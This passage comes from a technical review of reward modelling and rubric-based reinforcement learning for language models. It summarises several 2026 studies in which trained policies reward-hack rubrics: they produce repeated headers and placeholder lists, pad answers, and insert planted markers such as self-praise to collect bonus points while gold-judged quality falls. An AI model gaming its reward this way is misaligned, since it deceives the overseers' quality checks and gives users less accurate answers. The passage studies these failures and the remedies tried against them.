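Excellent responses are rare in a starting policy's output, so a stronger model is the obvious source of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They sampled 5,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy, Qwen3 8B Base, and 5,000 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4.1 choose the better response in each pair. They trained reward models on these pairs, then trained the policy with GRPO. The table compares the results with those for rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Win rate is measured against a stronger version of the Qwen model,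 with GPT-4.1 as judge, and HealthBench is a medical benchmark that uses criteria written by experts.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, starting policy's pairs | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's pairs | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both sets | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with responses from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

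Training the reward model only on pairs of Gemini's responses made it worse. Adding those pairs to the starting policy's pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which the team takes as a sign that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge prefers. Both responses in every pair came from the same model, so authorship could not predict the label. Keeping only within-policy pairs is the simplest protection against authorship shortcuts, but it evidently doesn't prevent this problem.

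A rubric belongs to one prompt and gives each criterion i a weight wᵢ. A second language model, the verifier, decides whether the response meets each criterion, with vᵢ equal to 1 if it does and 0 if not. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A stronger model's phrasing can't raise this score unless a criterion rewards it or it influences the verifier. To separate excellent answers from good ones, the method gives GPT-4.1 the two responses that score highest under the current rubric and prompts it to write criteria that distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

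The refined rubrics delayed overoptimization in extended training, but it still appeared late in the runs. They also remained poor at comparing high-quality responses, the most important task according to the theory. They agreed with the judge on 48 percent of these pairs, up from 40 percent for the initial rubrics, with ties counted as errors.

### Overoptimization of rubric rewards

In later experiments with rubrics, quality rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to separate medical questions, which had their own rubrics. Sonnet's score, which they treat as the gold score, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then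 declined. GPT-4o mini's score kept rising, to 72 percent, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Their remedy drops a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion counts toward the reward every time. The table shows the effect of dropping about half the criteria.

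| Training | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced the decline in gold score, but the score still fell by 16 points on science questions. Each row comes from a single run. Without dropout, the policy's answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" on any prompt.

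No one fitted these rewards to comparisons between policies, so the kind of shortcut IRM targets can't be the main cause. But rubrics can still reflect the habits of whoever wrote the examples. One of the medical rubrics, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms. Criteria like these seem to come from one particular answer.

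Better verifiers solve part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models recheck each criterion that the verifier judged the policy to have newly satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training when GPT-4o mini was the verifier, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a stronger verifier.

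Even with the stronger verifier, the policy learned to exploit gaps in the rubrics. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of some content, and little of it penalized errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the problem, though they did not test that by changing the weights. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before reinforcement learning starts.

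### What past policies can expose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known flaw into the reward by adding 0.5 points to a rubric score whenever a response contained an irrelevant marker, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four kinds of marker on two datasets. In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to produce the marker while the original rubric score stalled or fell. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training on medical questions raised the score to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

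Because the bonus is the same for every author, a reward model that learned it would pass the IRM test, as with the biased judge discussed earlier.

The timing ranged from step 68 to step 478. Policies found a marker sooner when it tended to accompany successful answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that in the two cases where nothing happened, the marker was too rare for the policy to discover in time. Rarity may therefore protect somewhat against features that no past policy used, but longer training would weaken that protection.

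Invariance over past policies should prevent training from amplifying a habit if the habit already distinguishes known policies, its link to preference changes from one pairing to another, and the penalty brings its weight well below β. Invariance can't be expected to protect against a habit that no past policy had, a bias that all the labels contain, or mistakes about quality that are equally common for every policy.

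Developers could widen the first category by choosing which policies to include. A policy that has exploited an earlier reward model produces responses with the features that model overrewarded, but without the quality that used to accompany them. IRM relies on this contrast. OpenAI's summarization data already includes some policies of this kind. Including them would expose the features that earlier reward models overrewarded, but training will push the next policy toward the features that the new reward model overrewards.
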